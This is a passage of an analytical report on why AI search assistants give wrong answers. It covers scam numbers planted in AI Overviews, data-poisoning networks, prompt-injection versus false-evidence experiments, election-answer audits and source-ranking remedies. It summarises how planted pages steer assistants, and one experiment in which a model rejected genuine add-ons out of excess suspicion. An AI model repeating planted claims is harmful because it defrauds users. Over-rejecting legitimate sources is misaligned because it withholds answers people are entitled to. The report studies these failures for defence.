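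Smaller brands were the most exposed, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky sites. Both patterns are consistent with data voids. Thousands of pages link to a famous brand's real shop, but few link to a small brand's. If a brand has no Norwegian site, there may be no page that says so, and therefore nothing to contradict a fake one.

In *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, Couch-Friedman (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode were presenting scam call centres' phone numbers as the official numbers of major travel companies. In her main example, Marcia Hannon needed to change flights with Swiss International Air Lines, but the number on the tickets was disconnected and the airline's chat queue had not moved for over an hour. She called a number that Google displayed, and a man posing as a Swiss agent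 persuaded her to authorise a payment. American Express flagged the resulting $4,500 charge as suspicious.

Couch-Friedman doesn't specify whether that number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result. In an earlier case, according to Android Authority, Alex Rivlin called a number that an AI Overview gave for the cruise line Royal Caribbean, shared his card details and then found unauthorised charges.

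Hannon's case also shows how a company can create a data void about itself. Swiss is the authoritative source for its own phone number, but the number it had given her no longer worked, and she could find no other contact information on its website.

The scale of these scams is uncertain. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes research that detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including airlines, travel platforms and banks. That figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers or victims there were. People who call the fake numbers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official fees. When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that its reward programme for security flaws did not cover misleading AI content. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one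 query to the next. Answers do vary, but even a scam number that appears only occasionally can cost callers a lot of money.

A company's own site is the authority on its phone number, however many other pages disagree, but the assistant still has to identify that site. A website's good reputation is not enough, because strangers can post on many reputable sites. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which very short user posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora were often enough to change an AI agent's output. Assistants use such sites a lot. The Decoder notes that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's test of AI Overviews.

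### The hot-dog champion

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a false article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it as fact. He describes the test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He had also written about traffic officers who were good at Hula-Hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up.

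One objection to the demonstration is that hardly anyone would ask about its topic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line. The demonstration is therefore better evidence about obscure facts, which include many of the details people need for everyday errands. It doesn't show that one page can overturn a well-documented fact.

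Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with her own article, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. He suspects this was because more pages repeated his claim by then, including his BBC article, which explained that it was false. This is only his guess about one failed attempt.

Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers (Ticong, 2026, *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). Google says the new wording clarifies rules it already enforced. Gizmodo reports that sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This should help, but Google has to detect the page first, and a fake phone number can harm people before then.

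### One claim on many sites

The Pravda network publishes false claims on a much larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza (2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers suspect that the network is aimed mainly at AI systems rather than human readers, a practice they call "LLM grooming". The goal would be for models to learn the claims in training or find them when they search. The strategy is plausible because models often treat copies of a claim as confirmation.

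Researchers disagree about whether it works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots the following month and found that 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% mentioned or linked to a Pravda site. The study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

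The study attributes the remaining cases to data voids. Of the 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts modelled on equally specific Pravda stories. If the network had broadly influenced the models, its sites should also have appeared in answers about widely covered topics. The evidence is limited because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. The two explanations also overlap, since a network that publishes details nobody else covers fills a data void, whether or not it planned to.

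Election questions offer better evidence of resistance. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten American states in June 2026. Government sites accounted for 60% of the 9,757 citations in answers to ordinary voter questions, and civic nonprofits for about another 25%. The study concludes that the citations show "no evidence of successful training data manipulation".

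Citations show which pages a model used but not what it learned in training, so the finding is stronger evidence that planted pages stayed out of the search-based answers than that the training data was clean. Officials, nonprofits and journalists also publish a great deal about elections. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that less visible civic processes may be more vulnerable, so the result is only weak evidence that planted pages would stay out of answers about something like a campsite's fee.

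### Rejecting the only source available

To resist a planted page, a model has to discount a source it has reason to distrust, even when that leaves it without an answer. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured this with generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each was labelled with its supposed source. The models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources and could answer "I don't know" to factual questions.

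The table shows how often models failed when the bad source was a rambling, conspiratorial document with no named author. In the first column, that document was the only source with an answer. In the second, an encyclopedia article gave a different answer. In the third, the two documents contained different facts, and the model failed if its summary of both included the fact from the bad source.

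| Model | Only the bad source | Encyclopedia disagrees | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the conspiratorial document. When it had no alternative (the first column, in effect a data void), it repeated the conspiratorial document every time. It could evidently tell which source was better, but it did not reject the bad one when that meant having no answer.

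The summaries show that a good page on the same subject may not be enough to counter a bad one. The encyclopedia article covered the agency but not the particular claim in the bad source, so nothing contradicted it. Similarly, an airline's website that doesn't list a phone number can't contradict a false one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the summaries but still made such mistakes. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but its summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

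Professional-looking falsehoods may be harder to reject than these documents. When Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting details into real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, GPT-4o failed 28.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% on the generated documents. They suggest the articles' similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

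### False claims and hidden instructions

A planted phone number is just a false statement in a place where the assistant looks for a true one. This differs from prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions to the model, such as a command to recommend a certain product.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and inserted false material into the search results. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant recommended the planted product or service. Hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, while several false sources that appeared to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time.

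That comparison changes several things at once, because the instructions were hidden in one page while the false sources were visible and numerous. In a closer comparison, the researchers put either instructions or false evidence in the same hidden parts of a page. The false evidence succeeded 2.4% of the time on average. With Gemini 3 Flash, instructions succeeded in one of 44 cases (2.3%) and false evidence in eight of 44 (18.2%).

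A likely reason is that a false claim looks much like a true one, so it is harder to notice than an instruction to an AI, which looks out of place on a page about insurance. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse suspicious instructions. An assistant could therefore resist prompt injection very well and still give out a scammer's phone number.

Across all the attacks, success rates ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply only when the false pages have already reached the search results, so they overstate the risk from an average false page. Guerra and colleagues, however, found no large differences between the three assistants they tested, perhaps because in a data void even a careful model has little to compare the false page against.

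Assistants that resist fake pages can also reject genuine ones. Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test with ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. When the search results included a fake add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But when the results were genuine, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight cases, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. An overly suspicious assistant could similarly refuse to give a new garage's real phone number because the only web page about the garage is its own.

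## How often public assistants make these errors

Most of the experiments described so far used questions or pages that researchers had picked to cause errors. They help explain how errors arise, but not how often people with ordinary questions get bad answers. Audits of public assistants come closer to measuring that. The audits below mostly concern elections, and the failure rates they report range from about 6% to 90%, partly because the researchers counted different things as failures.

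### Fifteen questions about each of ten states

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten American states, such as "Can I vote by mail in Utah?", in both English and Spanish. This produced 900 answers in each language. The models could search the web but didn't have to. The researchers had already written a full answer to each question from official sources. A language model compared the assistants' answers with these references, and seven analysts then sorted the answers by hand.

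An answer counted as incomplete if its core was correct but following it could still cause a voter trouble, for example because it left out a required step. It counted as outdated if it presented an earlier election's dates or the old version of a recently changed law as current, and as inaccurate if it contradicted the reference in some other way. In English, 71% of answers passed, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% passed, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate.

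| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from other published results. Each model answered 150 questions per language, once each, so chance could easily explain the five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini in English, but not the 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok.

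DeepSeek relied on past election cycles in 20% of its English answers. That is about 30 of the roughly 54 outdated English answers in the audit. The other five models together had a rate of about 3%. Across its answers, DeepSeek also described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 cases. A model that treats an earlier year as the present would make this kind of mistake.

The models did much better with false claims about elections. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked five leading questions per state, such as whether a voting machine can flip a vote. The models rejected the misleading claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. Journalists and fact-checkers have written far more about these claims than about how long an Arizona voter has to fix a signature.

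### Why the Spanish answers were worse

About 64% of the drop in Spanish came from incomplete answers. The models often got the main point right but left out a deadline or an exception. Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation also caused some errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

Skipped searches may explain more of the gap between English and Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only a third of answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. They suspect the model had not searched for these. When the questions were leading, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links. If the same shares held for ordinary questions, answers with citations would have been complete about 72% of the time in English and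 64% in Spanish. The gap would then be about 8 points instead of 16, so skipped searches could account for roughly half of it. But this estimate uses figures from a different set of questions, and models may also skip searches on questions they would have answered badly anyway.

### A deadline in Arizona and a ballot field in Utah

Arizona voters have a few days after Election Day to fix a mail ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. In elections that included a federal office, the limit used to be five business days, but a later act, HB 2785, changed it to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 election cycles. Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday, 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday, 8 November. A voter who relied on the old rule would have expected a deadline of Tuesday, 10 November, and would have been too late if they acted on Monday, 9 November.

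Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline, and 7 of the 12 answers to this question were outdated or inaccurate. A voter who checked one assistant against another would quite likely have gotten the same wrong date from both.

De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find, and that the models were not otherwise at fault. Arizona's overall results fit this explanation. No model got more than 70% of the state's questions right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart, whereas in Ohio accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%. But at most seven of the ten answers from the five models that made the mistake contained it, and Gemini never made it, so the current rule may have been available but hard to find.

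Arizona's replacement rule is temporary. Unless the legislature acts, five business days could become the right answer again after 2026, much as 7% did for Germany's tax on restaurant meals. An assistant that simply prefers the newest rule would then wrongly give the expired replacement.

Utah's example concerns what an assistant leaves out. Voters there are supposed to fill in a field on their mail ballots with four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers to a question specifically about this field explained the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature check.

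The figures of four out of 36 and ten out of 12 are not quite comparable. The 27 answers that never mentioned the digits left out a required step, but they did not frighten anybody about forgetting it. The five that mentioned the digits without the signature check could have led a voter to think that an incomplete ballot was lost. Among answers that mentioned the digits, the comparison is four of nine against ten of 12, and with so few answers that difference might be chance. Still, the models could evidently find or recall the rule when somebody asked about it. A voter has to know that the field exists before asking, so an audit made up only of narrow questions would make the assistants look more helpful than they are.

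Models made similar errors on two other questions. They told Pennsylvania voters that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself void a mail ballot, although a 2025 court ruling had established otherwise. All six models made this mistake in at least one language. They also often said that a Minnesota absentee voter's witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, when any adult US citizen has been able to serve since 2024. These errors make voting look harder than it is. For example, a Pennsylvanian who forgot to date the envelope and believes the old rule might not bother to mail the ballot.

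These questions about Arizona, Pennsylvania and Minnesota, and one about changes of address in Ohio, had the most outdated or inaccurate answers of the 150 questions in the audit. They account for only about a tenth of all such answers, so correcting the answers to these questions would leave most of the errors.

### Why official citations did not predict accuracy

The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, drew 95% and 38% of their citations from government sites. The other four each drew more than half of their citations from government sites, yet only 61% to 66% of their English answers passed. The number of citations didn't matter much either, since GPT-5.5 averaged about three per answer and Gemini about nine.

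One explanation is that official sites also host old rules. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to look for stale pages, outdated PDFs and material from earlier elections that is still online. An old voter guide has the same ".gov" address as the current one, so citing either counts as citing an official source. This fits the Arizona case well, because the superseded deadline was once the law and could easily appear in a genuine official document. But the published results don't show how many of the wrong answers cited such a page.

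Omission is another explanation that fits more of the data. Incomplete answers were the largest group of failures, and an answer can draw on the right page and still leave out an important exception. The citation count also doesn't measure whether a cited page supported the answer or came from the right state or county.

Gemini's result is less surprising because civil society groups, such as election nonprofits, often reproduce the official rules, and an up-to-date copy gives the same deadline as the original.

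The comparison also covers only six models, which differ in much more than their sources. GPT-5.5 might beat Grok whatever pages the two models used, so the comparison doesn't show that official sources are useless. To find out whether they help, researchers would have to compare answers from the same model, or change the pages it receives and keep everything else fixed. The low scores of answers without citations suggest that having a reasonable source matters a good deal, and that a model with one still has to find the rule in force and include the exceptions.

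Among the five models that De la Fuente and colleagues reached through developer interfaces, those with a higher average cost per answer tended to be more accurate. GPT-5.5 cost 17.5 cents per answer and DeepSeek 1.7 cents. This doesn't support the researchers' inference that voters who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get poor guidance, because they chose models that consumers could use for free, including GPT-5.5, and never tested a paid tier.

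### The October test and the companies' replies

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a much larger project by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. The consultancy Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type. McQue covered the project for NPR the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

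In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics included outdated or inaccurate information. In 5.9%, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, and leaving out Claude and Copilot would lower the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%.

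The announcement does not give the search settings. The answers averaged about ten citations each, so many of them presumably came from a search, but one product could still have searched much less than the others.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the companies' responses to NPR. Anthropic's spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through a developer interface instead of the public app. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's answers from both and found them similar. That comparison is relevant, but it was internal, and outsiders would need to see it to judge it. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers and didn't dispute the figures. OpenAI complained about an unrepresentative experiment, but it was referring to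 a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, so the complaint doesn't apply to the 13.9% figure.

Claude's result differs sharply from the July test of 15 assistants, in which none of its 100 answers was outdated or wrong. Copilot did badly in both tests. The tests used different questions and possibly different Claude models, and the July test used the consumer products in their default settings. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, but we can't tell which did from the published figures, so neither number can be treated as Claude's general error rate.

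The October project also found a language gap, but in how often the assistants did not answer. The same questions about voting led to a refusal, an error message or no response 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English. A product that refuses more often can appear more accurate, depending on whether the researchers count refusals as answers.

### A British benchmark without web search

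The CitizenQuery benchmark, which Majithia and colleagues built from GOV.UK pages, has 22,066 questions about government services. The 11 models answered from stored knowledge, without web search, so the benchmark measures something different from the other tests here. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

The scoring begins by splitting both the reference answer and the model's answer into small factual claims. If the reference has $K$ facts and the model makes $\hat K$ claims, of which the reference supports $S$, then

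$$P=\frac{S}{\hat K},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports, $R$ is roughly the share of the reference that the model covered, and $F$ is high only when both are.

Suppose a reference answer about renewing a licence contains five facts. One model gives all five and adds five true statements that aren't in the reference, so $P=0.5$, $R=1$ and $F=0.67$. Another gives four of the facts and the wrong fee, so $P$, $R$ and $F$ are all 0.8. The second answer scores higher despite the wrong fee. An average score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 13% of the answers were wrong.

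With no examples in the prompt, average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's score is slightly odd, because it made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. For Haiku to average 0.87, the judge, a small Llama model, must have counted over three-quarters of its claims as supported by references of about 500 characters. Repetitive answers or a lenient judge could help explain this, but the researchers' spot checks found little repetition and close agreement with human judges.

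ChatGPT 5.2 had a lower average (0.81) than Haiku but a higher median (0.96 compared with 0.92). Its typical answer matched the reference almost perfectly, but a minority matched it very poorly. That pattern is hard for somebody with one question about a benefit to deal with, because most experience with the assistant would suggest that it can be trusted. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions, although they could not check whether a rule had changed.

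The benchmark can't measure how often these models give outdated information. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that its reference answers stay fixed while GOV.UK changes. A model that gives a new fee would therefore lose marks. They plan regular updates and leave testing with web search to later work.

### Why the rates differ so much

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Some errors were outdated facts, such as naming Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.

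The company Forum AI reported the highest rate. It found factual errors in nearly 36% of the answers four chatbots gave about elections, and 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Web search | Narrower definition of failure | Wider definition of failure |
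|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | On | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% | Also incomplete: 29% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Not specified | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% | Any outdated or inaccurate fact: 13.9% |
| EBU and BBC, news | Available | Major accuracy problem: 20% | Any significant problem: 45% |
| Forum AI, elections | Not specified | Factual error: nearly 36% | Error, bias or poor sources: 90% |

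In each row, the wider definition more than doubles the rate for the same answers. The choice of definition can also make an assistant look better. States United's second round found no factual errors, although many of the lists of candidates were incomplete.

When an answer to a practical query leaves out a deadline, it makes sense to count that as a failure, because the person can miss the deadline. If the person only wanted a date and the answer gives the right one, a poor choice of source doesn't make that answer less useful, though it affects whether anyone should trust the next one.

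The choice of questions matters just as much. Suppose an assistant is wrong 40% of the time about rules that changed recently and 4% of the time about the rest. If $w$ is the share of questions about recent changes, its overall error rate is

$$0.40w+0.04(1-w).$$

An audit with half its questions about recent changes would report an error rate of 22%, but people would experience a rate of 5.8% if only 5% of their questions concerned such changes. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly for recent changes in the law, and they warn that their results reflect higher-risk conditions. The October project used autocomplete phrases, which bring it closer to real use, but what people type into a search box may differ from what they ask a chatbot. The project also covered only close races.

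An audit that asks each question once can't show whether an assistant would repeat its errors. Suppose the audit finds 15 errors in 150 answers. The assistant might always get those 15 questions wrong, or it might have a 10% chance of error on every question. If it always gets the same questions wrong, asking again won't expose the errors, but the developer has a short list of facts to fix. If the errors are random, asking again might expose them, but repeating the audit would produce a different list. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their results can't distinguish between these cases, although they saw models get the same issue right in one answer and wrong in another.

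De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the public app's instructions and safeguards, so their results may not hold for the public apps. Real users also have saved memories and ask follow-up questions, which could make an answer better or worse.

OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June test may not fully capture the effect of such partnerships, so GPT-5.5's score may already be out of date.

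Accuracy has probably improved since 2024, but these tests can't show by how much. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test that year in which expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model, Llama 2, told Californians that they could vote by text message. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that four of five chatbots wrongly said Nevada voters couldn't register close to Election Day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. In 2026, 12% of English answers were outdated or inaccurate, but the raters, questions and standards were all different.

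### From voting rules to bus times

None of these tests measured answers about bus times or opening hours, so their error rates may not apply to such questions. A departure time has fewer exceptions than a rule about mail ballots, so incomplete answers might be less common. Outdated answers could well be more common, because timetables change several times a year and fewer people write about them.

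A transit agency could measure how often public apps make these errors fairly easily, because its own timetable data supply the correct answers. It could pick trips at random on dates before and after a seasonal change and ask the apps about them in riders' own words. About 400 questions would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within three percentage points. If the agency chose trips whose times differ between the two seasons, it could also sort the errors by likely cause. A wrong answer that matches the other season's timetable probably comes from a real page for the wrong season, while one that matches neither is more likely a misreading or an invention.

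## Ways to make assistants use the right source

An assistant can give a rider an outdated departure time because its search ranked a blog above the transit agency, because it never consulted the agency's own data, or because the agency left last season's schedule online without an end date. Developers can change how an assistant ranks pages, which pages it may use, whether it looks facts up in an official database, and how it words the answer. Publishers can change their pages. Each remedy addresses only some of these errors.

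### Giving some types of source more weight

A simple way to favour official pages is to multiply each page's similarity to the query by a fixed number for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the rule

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d),$$

where $s_d$ is the type of source that document $d$ comes from and $\lambda$ is its prior, a number the researchers chose by judgement. Government pages get 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and pages of unknown type 0.35.

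Suppose that a search for Route 676 in October returns the agency's fall timetable and a blog with a copy of the spring one. The blog's wording is closer to the question, so it ranks first on similarity alone, with 0.84 to the agency's 0.78. With the priors, the blog scores $0.84\times0.50=0.42$ and the agency $0.78\times0.90=0.70$, so the agency ranks first. A government page with a similarity above 0.56 will always outrank a blog, because similarity can't exceed 1 and a blog therefore can't score above 0.50.

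But if the old spring timetable is still on the agency's site, it also has a similarity of about 0.78 and a prior of 0.90, so it scores 0.70 too. The prior multiplies both similarities by the same number, so it can't rank the current timetable above the old one.

A fixed prior can also favour the wrong page. If a newspaper reports a new parking fee before the city updates its website, the city's outdated page outranks the article unless the article's similarity is more than 1.2 times as high. A private ferry company might count as "unknown", far below a government tourism page, although the company sets the sailing times. A better rule would let the weight depend on the question, and add the chance that the page holds at the time $t$ when the person needs the answer:

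$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d,q)\times P(t\in I_d).$$

Nam and colleagues similarly used a score for dates to rank amended regulations, and it helped. The hard part is supplying the inputs, because web pages often don't specify who sets a fact or when it stops being true.

The evidence for the simple rule is thin. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested it on 120 health documents with ten queries, and the average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6. They judged relevance by topic, not by whether a document was correct, so the gain may partly reflect which topics the better sources in this small collection covered.

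They also planted ten documents with false medical claims, all labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Their share of the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28, a small improvement given that every label was accurate. The share went down for four queries, stayed the same for four and went up for two. Documents falsely labelled as reputable were harder to keep out, and scammers have an incentive to use such labels.

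An optional step in the same system raises a page's weight if its closest neighbours have high weights. It made little difference in the test, but it would be a poor idea for timetables because it would reward copying. A blog that copied its table from the agency will have the agency's pages as neighbours. If three of them had a similarity of 0.95, the blog's weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.76.

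### Estimating reliability from agreement

Instead of choosing the weights by hand, a developer can estimate them from how often sources agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this in four steps:

1. A model answers a set of test questions from one source at a time.
2. The sources vote on each question, with equal weights at first.
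3. Each source gets a score $w$, the share of its answers that match the winning answer. Questions it couldn't answer don't count.
4. With $N$ sources, each source's new weight is $Nw-1$. The vote is repeated with the new weights until they settle.

With four sources, one that matches the winner 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.6, and one that matches 40% of the time gets 0.6, so one good source can outvote three poor ones. In simulations with sources of mixed quality, this method was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

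It can fail when sources copy each other. Suppose the four sources are a ferry operator and three blogs that copied its old timetable. Of ten test questions, six concern sailings that have since changed. The blogs outvote the operator on those six, so they match the winning answer on all ten questions and each get a weight of 3. The operator matches it on only four and gets 0.6. Voting again with these weights doesn't change the result, so the operator is still rated the least reliable source, even though it sets the timetable. Training a model to ignore repeated claims, as Schuster and colleagues did, might not help if each blog has reworded its copy.

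The method suits claims that many people check independently. Hwang and colleagues tested it on real statements, using Google News to cross-check them. They estimated one politician's reliability at 17.5%, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0% and the true figure 73.8%. The method judged 94.9% of the politician's claims correctly but 79.5% of the account's posts, because few other sources covered such recent news. The researchers warn that specialised topics pose the same difficulty, and a campsite's fee would be at least as hard to cross-check. The estimates must also be updated regularly, since a reliable source can become unreliable.

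A developer could also ask the model which documents deserve trust. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), doing so raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 85.03% to 85.19%. The benchmark, TruthfulQA, has about 800 questions, so this is roughly one more right answer. Hu and colleagues got a much larger gain from a separate filtering step, but the pages they had planted had obviously suspicious addresses, so such a step may catch less in ordinary search results.

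### Limiting the assistant to approved pages

An assistant that can read only approved pages won't repeat a scammer's phone number or a forum joke. GOV.UK Chat, for example, draws only on guidance from the British government's website. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the chatbot's official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. More than 7,800 people had used it since a quiet release in March.

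According to the Government Digital Service, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% after the pilots. The agency credits its data scientists and better underlying models. Restricting the chatbot to official guidance probably doesn't explain the rise, because that restriction seems to have applied throughout. If the 90% applies to the questions the chatbot answers, and it answers 88% of questions within its remit, about 79% of those questions get an accurate answer. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question.

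Some of the changes address problems common to all search systems. The Government Digital Service describes a system that filters pages by their metadata to favour authoritative, up-to-date guidance, then adjusts the ranking by document type. When the system splits pages into sections, it keeps the text with the headings above it. A timetable's departure times would therefore stay with the starting date in the heading.

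These are the agency's own figures, and it checks facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that copied an outdated page could count as accurate. The agency also reports that the chatbot beats popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no scores for those assistants.

The Icelandic study by Einarsson and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by having the same model answer 287 questions about the European Union twice, once from the service's archive and once by searching the web. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the archive answers they evaluated addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web answers. The archive had not changed since 2013, so it often had nothing on events in 2026. When the assistant failed to answer from the archive, it acknowledged 87% of the time that the archive lacked the information.

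Answers that did address the question were similarly accurate, at 89% for the archive and 85% for the web. The table applies these rates to 100 questions.

| | Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | Question not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Web search | 78 | 14 | 8 |

Using the web gives about 35 more accurate answers and 8 more inaccurate ones. On these figures, it is the better choice unless the harm from an inaccurate answer is more than about four times the benefit of an accurate one. The web therefore seems the better choice for a question about fisheries policy, but not for one about the last day to register to vote. The comparison is rough because the two approaches were tested on different questions, and the reviewers were five paid students with a background in European affairs.

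The archive's lower rate of flagged sources is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because reviewers used different criteria for the archive and the web. They flagged a source in only 6% of archive answers, far fewer than for the web, but they could flag an archive article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

A softer option is to tell the model which sites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues asked the questions with and without a list of trusted sites in the prompt. Listed sites made up 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. A developer who needs the assistant to use only listed sites has to enforce the list in the search system.

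Einarsson and colleagues point out that a public body gains editorial power over what citizens read when it chooses the sites on an approved list. They suggest letting users choose which sites a search may draw on, though few mainstream assistants offer this. Editorial power is a serious concern for questions about a referendum, where people disagree about which newspapers are fair. It matters less for a bus timetable, because the transit agency sets the departure times.

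Staff still need to keep approved pages up to date. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) reports on chatbots that community colleges bought to answer students' questions. East Los Angeles College's chatbot named a former president, Alberto Román, as the current one and gave the wrong schedule for the financial aid office. It used a library of questions and answers that staff reviewed at least once or twice a year. If staff review an answer every six months and the fact changes at a random point in between, the wrong answer stays up for three months on average. Office hours that change each term could be wrong for most of the term.

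An assistant may fail to use the right information even when its library contains it. Fresno City College's chatbot gave a student accurate information about free food on campus only when the question contained a typo, and reporters repeatedly got the same result.

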